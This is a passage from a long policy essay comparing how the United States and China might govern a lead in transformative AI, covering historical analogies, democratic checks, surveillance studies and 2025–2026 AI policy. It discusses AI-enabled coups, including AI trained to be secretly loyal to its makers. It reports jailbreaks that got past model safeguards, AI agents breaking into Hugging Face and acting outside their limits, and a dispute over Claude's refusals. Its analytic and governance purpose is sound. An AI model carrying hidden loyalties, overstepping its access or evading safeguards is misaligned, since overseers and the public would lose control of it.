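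The Soviet government nevertheless secretly developed smallpox as a weapon, and continued after the disease had been eradicated and most people were no longer being vaccinated. This shows that a government can do enormous good with a technology while preparing to misuse it.

### How a lead in AI would differ

| Case | Careful | Inclusive | Humane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan | No. The president misunderstood the target | No | No |
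| American monopoly after the war | Partly. Truman kept close control, but work on larger bombs continued | Partly. America offered to share control on terms that protected its lead | Mostly, though not towards the people of Bikini |
| Opium War | No. Ministers risked a war over smuggled drugs | No | No |
| Suppression of the slave trade | Partly. Britain preferred treaties but sometimes used force | Partly. Africans gained freedom but little say | Mostly, though many freed people had to work for Britain |
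| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes in the main trials, less so where governments approved vaccines early | Late, after producers had served themselves | Partly. Donations saved lives, but delay cost many |
| Smallpox eradication | Yes for the campaign, no for the Soviet weapons programme | Yes | Yes, apart from the weapons |

A government with a decisive lead in AI could copy an AI doctor or engineer for other countries at little cost, and the record of vaccines and smallpox suggests that governments often share when it costs them little. The lead would also make using force less risky. America held back when attacking the Soviet Union would have meant a terrible war, but Britain attacked China in 1840 when it expected to win easily. A government with far better weapons and intelligence than everyone else would be closer to Britain's position.

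A lead in transformative AI would also be useful for more things than America's nuclear lead was. The bomb could destroy cities, but it could not find hidden factories, occupy territory or run an economy. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that extra nuclear weapons are worth little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas they see no obvious level at which more powerful AI would stop being useful. According to Astral Codex Ten, however, rivals will probably stay close behind unless AI suddenly starts improving itself very fast. If that is right, the history of the bomb is a poor guide and most of the dangers are smaller.

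A shared authority over AI would face some of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan, and its inspectors would have a harder job. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AI could help monitor agreements, but each side would have to trust that AI.

America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, partly because spies helped the Soviet Union to catch up. Truman was president throughout, so his dislike of the bomb could influence policy the whole time. A lead that lasted for decades would pass to leaders with other views. If each leader independently had a 90% chance of refusing to use it for conquest, the chance that five in a row would refuse is 59%, and for ten it is 35%. Truman had also become more cautious after seeing what the bomb did to two cities, but a government could not learn from its first mistake with AI if that mistake were permanent.

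Finally, states needed many people to use each of the earlier leads. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 workers at its peak, Britain needed thousands of sailors to fight China or chase slavers, and vaccines needed nurses to give them. A ruler with the obedient machines that Aschenbrenner fears might need very few people.

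## Whether checks on rulers would survive the technology

The case for accountable governments assumes that they will stay accountable. Courts, voters and legislatures can restrain a president only while the people who carry out his orders respect court rulings, election results and laws. AI could do much of the work these people do, so it might remove the checks that make an elected government safer than others.

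### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly or avoided using force. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the outcome partly to the citizens who had resisted and to the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

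Refusing orders does not always work. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He went to prison and other officers led the troops in, but the party still had to find officers willing to do it.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on officers and officials. Once AI matches the best people at planning, weapons design, hacking, persuasion and administration, a small group could use it in place of thousands of them. The group might be a head of state and a few allies, some generals, or the managers of an AI company.

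They identify three things that would make such a coup more likely. AI workers might be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to its rules. An official whose boss tells him to falsify an election result can resign or call a journalist, but an obedient AI would do it. Someone who helped to train an AI might also have made it secretly loyal to him, and it could then pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped to build. Finally, a few people might have much stronger AI than anyone else, so that courts and opposition parties could not understand what was happening in time to stop it.

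With AI that recognises faces and reads messages, a government could do much of its surveillance with far fewer people than it once took. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time to watch a population of some 16 million, or one for every 180 people. At that rate China would need almost eight million.

Seizing power this way requires AI that obeys the plotters. If alignment proves very hard, they could not rely on it, though they might cause a different disaster by trying. Replacing soldiers would also take large numbers of robots or drones. If many companies and agencies had similar AI, no small group could easily overpower the rest. The danger is greatest when one secret project pulls far ahead, which is also the most likely way for a state to gain a decisive lead.

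Davidson and his co-authors also consider a seizure of power that might not look like a coup, in which elected leaders use AI to weaken the checks on them one at a time.

### Governments that do not need their people's work

80,000 Hours gives an economic version of the argument in its notes to an interview with Davidson. Industrial countries needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, which helped democracy flourish. AI that could do those citizens' jobs might reverse this.

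Taxes are one reason governments depend on their citizens. In 2024 the US federal government got about 84% of its revenue from personal income tax and payroll taxes, so it could hardly function if most people stopped working. If AI did most of the work, the government would have to get more of its revenue from the companies that owned the AI. It might then care more about keeping those companies happy than about its citizens' health or education.

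Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call this danger "the intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that live off oil. Michael Ross (2012) found that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely than others to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Income that does not depend on citizens therefore seems less dangerous where strong checks already exist.

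Pensioners are a more hopeful comparison. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. They also paid taxes for decades, and many of their children would otherwise have to support them. People who lost their jobs to AI might do equally well if their votes still counted. A government would still have to please its people if it needed their votes but not their work. If it needed only their work, it would have to keep them fit for it, and if it needed neither, it would have no selfish reason to do anything for them.

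### What facial recognition did for Chinese officials

China provides the best data on whether AI has already made rulers more secure. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition there between 2013 and 2020. They compared 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from a global news database with about three million government contracts, including about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had given to AI companies.

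They first tested whether unrest led security agencies to buy more of the technology. In simplified form, their equation was

purchases(i, t+1) = b × unrest(i, t) + place effect + quarter effect + local conditions + error,

where i is a prefecture, an area smaller than a province, and t is a quarter of a year. The place and quarter effects remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected all of China at once. They estimated b at about 0.20, with purchases and unrest both in standard deviations. In rough terms, 18 more incidents in one quarter went with 0.7 more contracts in the next, when the average prefecture signed 1.7.

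Fast-growing cities might have had both more protests and more money for cameras. To rule this out, the researchers used local weather. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm could affect whether anyone protested locally, but it would not by itself make the police buy software. This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore studied periods when the weather favoured unrest, and found that such weather led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Security agencies that bought more also hired fewer police afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, which broadly fits Davidson's argument.

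The companies benefited too. Two years after winning a first security contract in a place with a lot of recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression can therefore fund innovation that makes repression easier.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They studied local unrest, which is very different from a plot among leaders. Their main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments and the central government, though the provincial government issued almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, where surveillance is especially harsh.

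*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. An earlier study by Xu Xu (2021) is closer to the economic argument. A ruler who can identify his opponents has less need to keep everyone else content, and the study found that local governments in China arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods after an older digital surveillance project reached their counties.

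Despite their surveillance, China's leaders faced public pressure in November 2022, when people in many cities protested against COVID controls. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, though the virus was also becoming impossible to contain. Police later used phone data to track down some of the protesters.

### How firm American checks are now

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States a liberal democracy score of 0.57 for 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, down from 0.79 in 2023. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and rests largely on experts' judgements. In a single year the United States fell from 20th to 51st among 179 countries, and for the first time in over 50 years V-Dem no longer counted it as a liberal democracy. A similar fall took more than four years in Viktor Orbán's Hungary and about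 a decade in Narendra Modi's India.

| Part of the American score | Before (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's checks on the president | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Courts' checks on the president | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. The midterm elections in November 2026 will be the next test. The Justice Department has sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter records, and courts have blocked much of Trump's order to change election rules without Congress.

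The weakening of Congress is especially relevant to AI. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all minor, and let him cancel spending it had approved. He also dismissed the inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. Inspectors general look for wrongdoing inside the government, and they would have to find out whether officials were misusing a secret AI project.

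The courts have held up better. Four federal judges ruled against Trump's orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area, and he soon said he would withdraw it. When the Court ruled against his tariffs two months later, he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues also report that his administration has refused to follow some court orders.

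Some observers think the damage is worse than V-Dem's label suggests. Steven Levitsky, a political scientist at Harvard, says America now has a type of authoritarian government. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) concludes that the country is no longer a pillar of liberal democracy, but it draws on V-Dem's report and so adds little independent evidence.

Before Trump's return, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) argued that expert ratings of democratic backsliding might partly reflect a gloomy mood, because more objective measures, such as how often rulers lose elections, showed little decline worldwide. Their doubt applies more to the exact size of the American fall than to the dismissals and cancelled spending, which anyone can check.

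Kurt Weyland (2024) compared 30 populist leaders in Latin America and Europe and concluded that such leaders destroy democracy only in unusual conditions. Left-wing populists needed a huge windfall of revenue, while right-wing populists needed to solve a severe crisis. This is reassuring about the United States today, which has old institutions and no such windfall. But transformative AI could produce an enormous windfall, or create a crisis that a president could claim to have solved.

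### How often lost checks come back

According to Nord and colleagues, countries have reversed roughly 70% of the episodes of backsliding in the current worldwide wave, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. They think strong courts and legislatures, a united opposition and sustained peaceful protest make reversal more likely. About seven million people joined protests against Trump on one day in October 2025, so America has at least some of these advantages.

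A reversal of democratic decline can be incomplete or short-lived. After eight years, Polish voters replaced a government that had weakened the courts and media, but in 2025 the country still scored below its 2015 level. Zambia became a democracy again in 2022 but had slipped back by 2025. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, followed such recoveries for longer and found that most did not last.

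The 70% figure also comes from a world in which no ruler could make his power permanent. Suppose 70% of backsliding countries would eventually recover, half of them within four years. If AI let whoever was in power after four years stay there for good, only 35% would recover. A democracy that was backsliding when transformative AI arrived might therefore never recover.

### A Chinese leader with no successor

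China has far fewer formal checks, and it recently gave up one of them. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms, but on 11 March 2018 the legislature, the National People's Congress, abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two.

The presidency is largely ceremonial. A Chinese leader's real power comes from heading the party and its Central Military Commission, and the law had never limited terms in those posts in the same way. But Xi Jinping's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had given up all three posts after about ten years, and many people had come to expect leaders to do so. Xi took a third term as party leader in October 2022 without naming a successor. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had removed or begun investigating five of the six officers who had joined him on the military commission in 2022.

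If Xi died or fell seriously ill, rivals might fight over who replaces him. A faction that controlled the AI behind surveillance or weapons could win quickly and might then be impossible to remove. An agreed successor would reduce that danger.

A leader's death rarely brings down an authoritarian regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016) found that when dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, their regimes survived in 92% of cases. But a leader's death is one of the few chances for a party-state to change direction, as China did after Mao. If AI made medicine much better, leaders could live longer and delay such changes by decades. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping telling Vladimir Putin that some people expect humans to live to 150 this century.

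### Losing checks compared with having few to lose

Anyone who favours an American lead because of America's checks on its rulers should allow for the chance that those checks will fail, which can greatly weaken the case for racing. In the earlier example of two rivals, a future led by country A was worth 0.8 and one led by country B 0.5, and racing made sense only if it cut the chance of keeping control of AI by less than 3 percentage points. If A might lose its checks, a future led by A is worth less, so that limit falls.

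| What happens to A's checks | Fall in the chance of control that cancels the gain from racing |
|---|---|
| They are certain to survive | 3.0 points |
| They have an even chance; without them A is as bad as B (0.5) | 1.7 points |
| They have an even chance; without them A is worse than B (0.3) | 0.7 points |

A government that had just seized power might well be worse than an established party-state. Its leaders would have shown they were willing to break the rules, and might depend on only a handful of people. Xi Jinping still governs China through a party with about 100 million members, some of whom can pass on information or delay carrying out orders.

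Even so, the comparison favours America unless its checks are very likely to fail or their failure would lead to something much worse than Chinese rule. A 50% chance of keeping independent courts and real elections is worth a lot when China has neither. Americans who want to defend those checks can still sue, publish and vote, while people in China who want to create them risk prison.

AI could also make both governments less dependent on workers, soldiers and officials, which would weaken an informal check on their power. Losing that check might hurt Chinese people more, since they have no elections or independent courts to fall back on.

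### Safeguards that might hold

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outside experts check the systems for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most powerful systems, and governments to stop any one person from controlling a large share of military AI. Legislators and judges would need access too, because they could not oversee an executive whose AI was far better than theirs.

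Courts need someone to enforce their decisions. The United States Marshals, who enforce federal court orders, work for the Justice Department, whose head the president can fire. If AI took over their work, a ruling against a president could be enforced only if the AI followed the court's order over a conflicting order from the president.

American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but reminding them of it can be risky. When six Democratic members of Congress told troops in November 2025 that they could refuse illegal orders, Trump accused the lawmakers of seditious behaviour "punishable by death". Officials and AI companies have since argued about what limits military AI should have.

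An AI would find it harder than a soldier to judge whether an order was lawful, because it might have only the information its operators chose to give it. Someone planning a coup could give it false information or retrain it until it obeyed. Changes to its training should therefore need approval from people who do not answer to the same leader. An AI that tried to remove leaders it judged unlawful could itself be dangerous. It would be safer for the AI to decline orders it judged unlawful and keep a record that a court or legislature could read.

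Dividing command among several AI systems protects against a coup only if the systems differ. Suppose a coup needed the help of five AI systems and each had a 20% chance of agreeing to help. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would help is about one in 3,000. If they were copies of the same model, it could be as high as 20%. A human army already has some of this protection because soldiers do not all think alike. To get the same protection from AI, a government would have to buy from several companies and give different people control of each system.

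China's leaders might accept divided command, since it would protect Xi from a general with his own AI. But training AI to obey the law would do little to restrain the party, because the 2018 amendments that ended presidential term limits also wrote the party's leadership into the first article of the constitution.

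## How governments have handled advanced AI so far

No government has transformative AI yet, but several already decide how companies test powerful models, which countries may buy the chips those models need, and what police and soldiers may do with AI. Their actions in 2025 and 2026 are the most direct evidence of how they might handle more powerful AI. Some of those actions reflect their position more than their character, because the United States is ahead in AI, China is behind, and Europe and Britain mostly use other countries' models.

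### What Washington has asked of AI companies

The American government has forced a company to withdraw its best models once, for less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, so the company had to switch both models off for everyone. The letter giving the order did not describe the danger in detail. CNN learned that Amazon had found a way round the safeguards on Fable, the version meant for the public, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic said that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

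The government lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). A careful government should hold back a system when outsiders find a danger in it. But the public had no way to judge this danger, and on paper the order cut off foreigners but not Americans, regardless of what they might do with the models.

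Ten days before that order, Trump had signed a gentler one. Under it, companies can choose to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, an earlier plan allowed 90 days, and the final version rules out compulsory licences. The National Security Agency runs secret tests under this earlier order, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the administration's first direct role in testing models before release. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Companies may find it hard to refuse such requests now that the government has shown it can shut a model down.

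In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and more people began to call for a federal law. Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and hacking attempts, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to hire an outside auditor, and to have independent board members oversee both.

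The accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Nobody can yet tell whether they will keep these promises. Because many of them already had internal safety teams, the accord required little of them, and it required nothing of the government.

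Trump has also declined to slow AI down. When he met Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government in the lead has more to lose by slowing down, so any American president might be similarly reluctant. But Aschenbrenner and Buchanan valued a lead because it would give America time to work on safety, and so far Washington has used very little of that time to do so.

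OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 after its agents had acted outside their limits. The company made that decision itself and will decide when to resume, so the pauses are weak evidence of how careful the American government is. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating several AI companies and may force executives to testify and hand over documents.

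### Laws in the American states

US state governments have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its law also protects employees who warn about such risks. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for approving auditors.

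These laws mostly require companies to disclose dangers, but do not require them to stop developing or releasing a dangerous model. An earlier version of New York's bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. That December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The states' persistence supports the case for accountable government, since people outside the president's control made rules he did not want. It offers less reassurance about a secret federal project, which no state could inspect. American courts could discourage caution. According to Crowell & Moring, private plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to "pace" development.

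### Europe's powers and Britain's tests

The European Union has the strictest law on powerful models in any democracy. Companies must normally test a model for severe risks if they used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and must report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order companies to withdraw them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. After four months, it is too early to know how the Commission will use these powers.

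That summer the EU also delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan. They were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and partly for fear of falling further behind America and China.

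Europe can more easily be strict about the most powerful models because most of the companies that make them are foreign, but being behind may also lead it to relax rules that burden its own companies. A fairer test of its caution would be whether it enforced the law against a European company that had taken the lead.

Britain has expert testers but few powers over AI companies. Its AI Security Institute examines models before release when companies agree to it, but can't stop a company from releasing one. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had tested more than 30 models and found ways round the safeguards of every one. Some safeguards had improved, however. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised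 binding rules for the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

### What Chinese regulators test for

Chinese companies must register a chatbot before they offer it to the public, and by late 2025 the internet regulator had registered more than 600 generative AI services. To register, a company has to test its own model for 31 kinds of risk. The official standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but it can refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

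In China, an AI service can't legally open to the public until it is registered, which gives the government a power that the US government has mostly declined to create. But the first risks listed in China's rules are political, such as undermining the socialist system. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, though a model could escape before any public release. California's law at least requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

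American government testers reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. The testers work for a rival government, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the gap is very large. It suggests that registration had not made DeepSeek's model hard to misuse. China's official safety framework covers loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it, and outsiders know little about any secret government tests.

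China's record is better on everyday harm. Since 15 July 2026 it has had rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. A draft published in December 2025 required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. Such limits count somewhat in the Communist Party's favour, because they restrict products that could make money.

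### Who may buy the chips

Export controls on AI chips are the clearest case of America deciding what other countries may have. In January 2025 President Biden issued a rule that let about 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, including India and Brazil, and barred sales to China. President Trump scrapped the rule in May and made separate deals instead. That November his administration approved sales to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two rich monarchies with a lot to offer in return, of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips per company.

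In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let China buy the H200, an older but still powerful chip, if the American government received 25% of the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that China had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

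A few days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. In Indonesia, a local company may therefore need a licence when an American company does not. Indonesians had no say in the rule, even if it makes the world safer by slowing China.

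China objects to all this, but it behaves similarly where it is ahead. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and has restricted their export. It also banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the controls as weapons that China could bring back. Each government shares less when it controls something the other needs, so China's generosity with AI models is weak evidence of what it would do with a lead.

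### A say and a share for other countries

The American government, like China's, has encouraged open-weight models. Its AI plan of July 2025 did so partly to get the rest of the world to build on American technology. Companies in both countries have mostly decided for themselves whether to release their models' weights, so neither government deserves much of the credit.

Governments have differed more sharply at international meetings. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later the United Nations General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, to appoint a scientific panel on AI with members from rich and poor countries. China gave up almost nothing by supporting the declaration and the panel, because neither can restrain it.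 The United States would have given up just as little by agreeing, so its refusals are more revealing than China's support.

Some governments outside the AI race have tried to share computing power. India has assembled more than 38,000 AI chips, which researchers and small companies can rent for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. This helps people who could not otherwise build anything, but a leading American company may use several times as many chips for one model.

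### Workers who lose their jobs to AI

Chinese courts have protected some workers whom AI replaced. A technology company in Hangzhou employed a man to check the quality of AI answers. It wanted to demote him and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000, and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law allows a dismissal if circumstances change so much that neither side can carry out the contract. A court decided in 2026 that adopting AI was the company's own choice and did not count as such a change. Beijing arbitrators had reached the same conclusion about a man who collected map data by hand.

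American employers can dismiss most workers without giving a reason. European workers usually have more protection, but the EU's delay also postponed a rule requiring employers to tell staff before using high-risk AI at work.

The Chinese rulings are narrow. Companies can still retrain people, negotiate their departure or stop hiring, and one court's decision does not bind other courts. But a country trying to catch up in AI has a reason to let companies adopt it as cheaply as possible, and officials still publicised decisions that make adoption more expensive. The government therefore seems to have priorities besides catching up, though officials may be motivated more by fear of unrest than by concern for the workers.

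### What America and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 meeting to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they do, both could become more careful without having to trust each other's intentions.

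They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". How much this restricts either government depends on what counts as "major", and on whether a person who approves a list of a thousand targets counts as being involved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes Xi speaking more generally about guarding against AI's risks and keeping it under human control. The Straits Times reports that the two governments promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough.

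Neither America nor China has publicly accepted inspections or stopped anything it was doing. Their talks still matter, because an alert about an escaped AI could save lives even if the two governments went on competing. But the talks give no say to other countries, which would also suffer from an accident. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a joint declaration on its responsible use. America and China declined to sign.

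### Watching people who cannot object

The Chinese government's use of surveillance technology in Xinjiang is the worst known case of a state using such tools on its own people. A police system there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police officers' app in 2019 and found that it treated legal behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or often leaving home by the back door, as suspicious. A leaked official document shows that in one week of June 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and that officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to detention camps for what they called education and training.

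The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. China's government says it was preventing terrorism and that everyone in the centres had "graduated" by the end of 2019. The software used to flag people was fairly crude by today's standards, and officials decided what to do with the people it flagged. Independent researchers can't work freely in Xinjiang, so nobody outside the government knows how much of the old system has been replaced with newer AI. Better AI might make fewer mistakes about who prayed or used a forbidden app, but detaining people for those things would be just as cruel.

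Companies from democracies have also supplied surveillance equipment to China. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American companies, including IBM, had sold technology to Chinese police that helped them build surveillance systems. Amnesty International found in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance tools to China. In a 2019 survey, the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with it from American ones. Chinese companies sold to more countries partly because their products were cheap and came with loans. Both Chinese and American companies sold to democracies and dictatorships.

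America blacklisted several Chinese surveillance companies in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang, and the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2021. Its own surveillance has since become harsher. In 2025 its immigration agency revived a contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel, and agents began using a facial-recognition phone app to identify people in the street. The people they stop are often migrants who can't vote. These migrants can still go to court, and lawyers and journalists can publicise abuses, so they are much better protected than people in Xinjiang.

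The EU bans some uses of AI outright, including building face databases by copying pictures from the internet, and lets police scan crowds for faces in real time only in limited cases. Britain has been buying more vans to do this kind of scanning.

### Choosing whom to bomb

The first detailed account of AI helping to choose large numbers of people to kill came from Israel's war in Gaza. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists, called the system a database, and said analysts had to check every target independently.

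A human was involved in every decision the officers described, so the promise Bessent reported from Shenzhen might not have prevented any of this. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, the system had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The officers also said that the army had at times allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians, a human decision that a perfectly accurate AI would not have changed.

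American forces used an AI targeting system called Maven in the first days of the war against Iran in 2026. The *Washington Post* reported that Maven relied partly on Anthropic's model Claude to suggest and rank targets. It is unclear whether using Maven led to more or fewer civilian deaths than slower planning would have. In 2025, Reuters found from procurement records that Chinese military buyers had sought systems built on DeepSeek's models. China's army has not fought a war with such systems, so we can't compare its restraint with America's or Israel's.

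### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Just before the war with Iran, the American government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disagreed over limits on military AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025. It wanted the military to guarantee that it would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The department insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let him bar military contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

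The department argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse an order. It showed the courts that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused during a mission (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). They also said they had no interest in illegal surveillance of Americans or in weapons that acted without human involvement. Many people who distrust Hegseth would still agree that an elected government, not a company, should decide how to defend the country.

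Anthropic replied that existing law was not enough. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could turn these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company also thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, and said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about these dangers.

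Each side has won one court ruling. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person". The majority found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements, and excused the department for skipping some required procedures. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent. The appeals court's decision was still the latest ruling in mid-November, and Anthropic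 had challenged it.

The department could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. By also telling other contractors to drop Anthropic, it warned every AI company that asking for limits could lose it business. But Anthropic was able to criticise the government, sue it and win one of its cases. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have tried this, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services.

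The appeals court's reasoning may still matter after this dispute ends. Two judges have now accepted that a model's training can make it a security risk because the model may refuse orders. A company that wanted military contracts would therefore have a reason to train its models to obey, while Davidson and his colleagues want companies to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. Congress could solve this by requiring military AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so that no company would have to negotiate for that.

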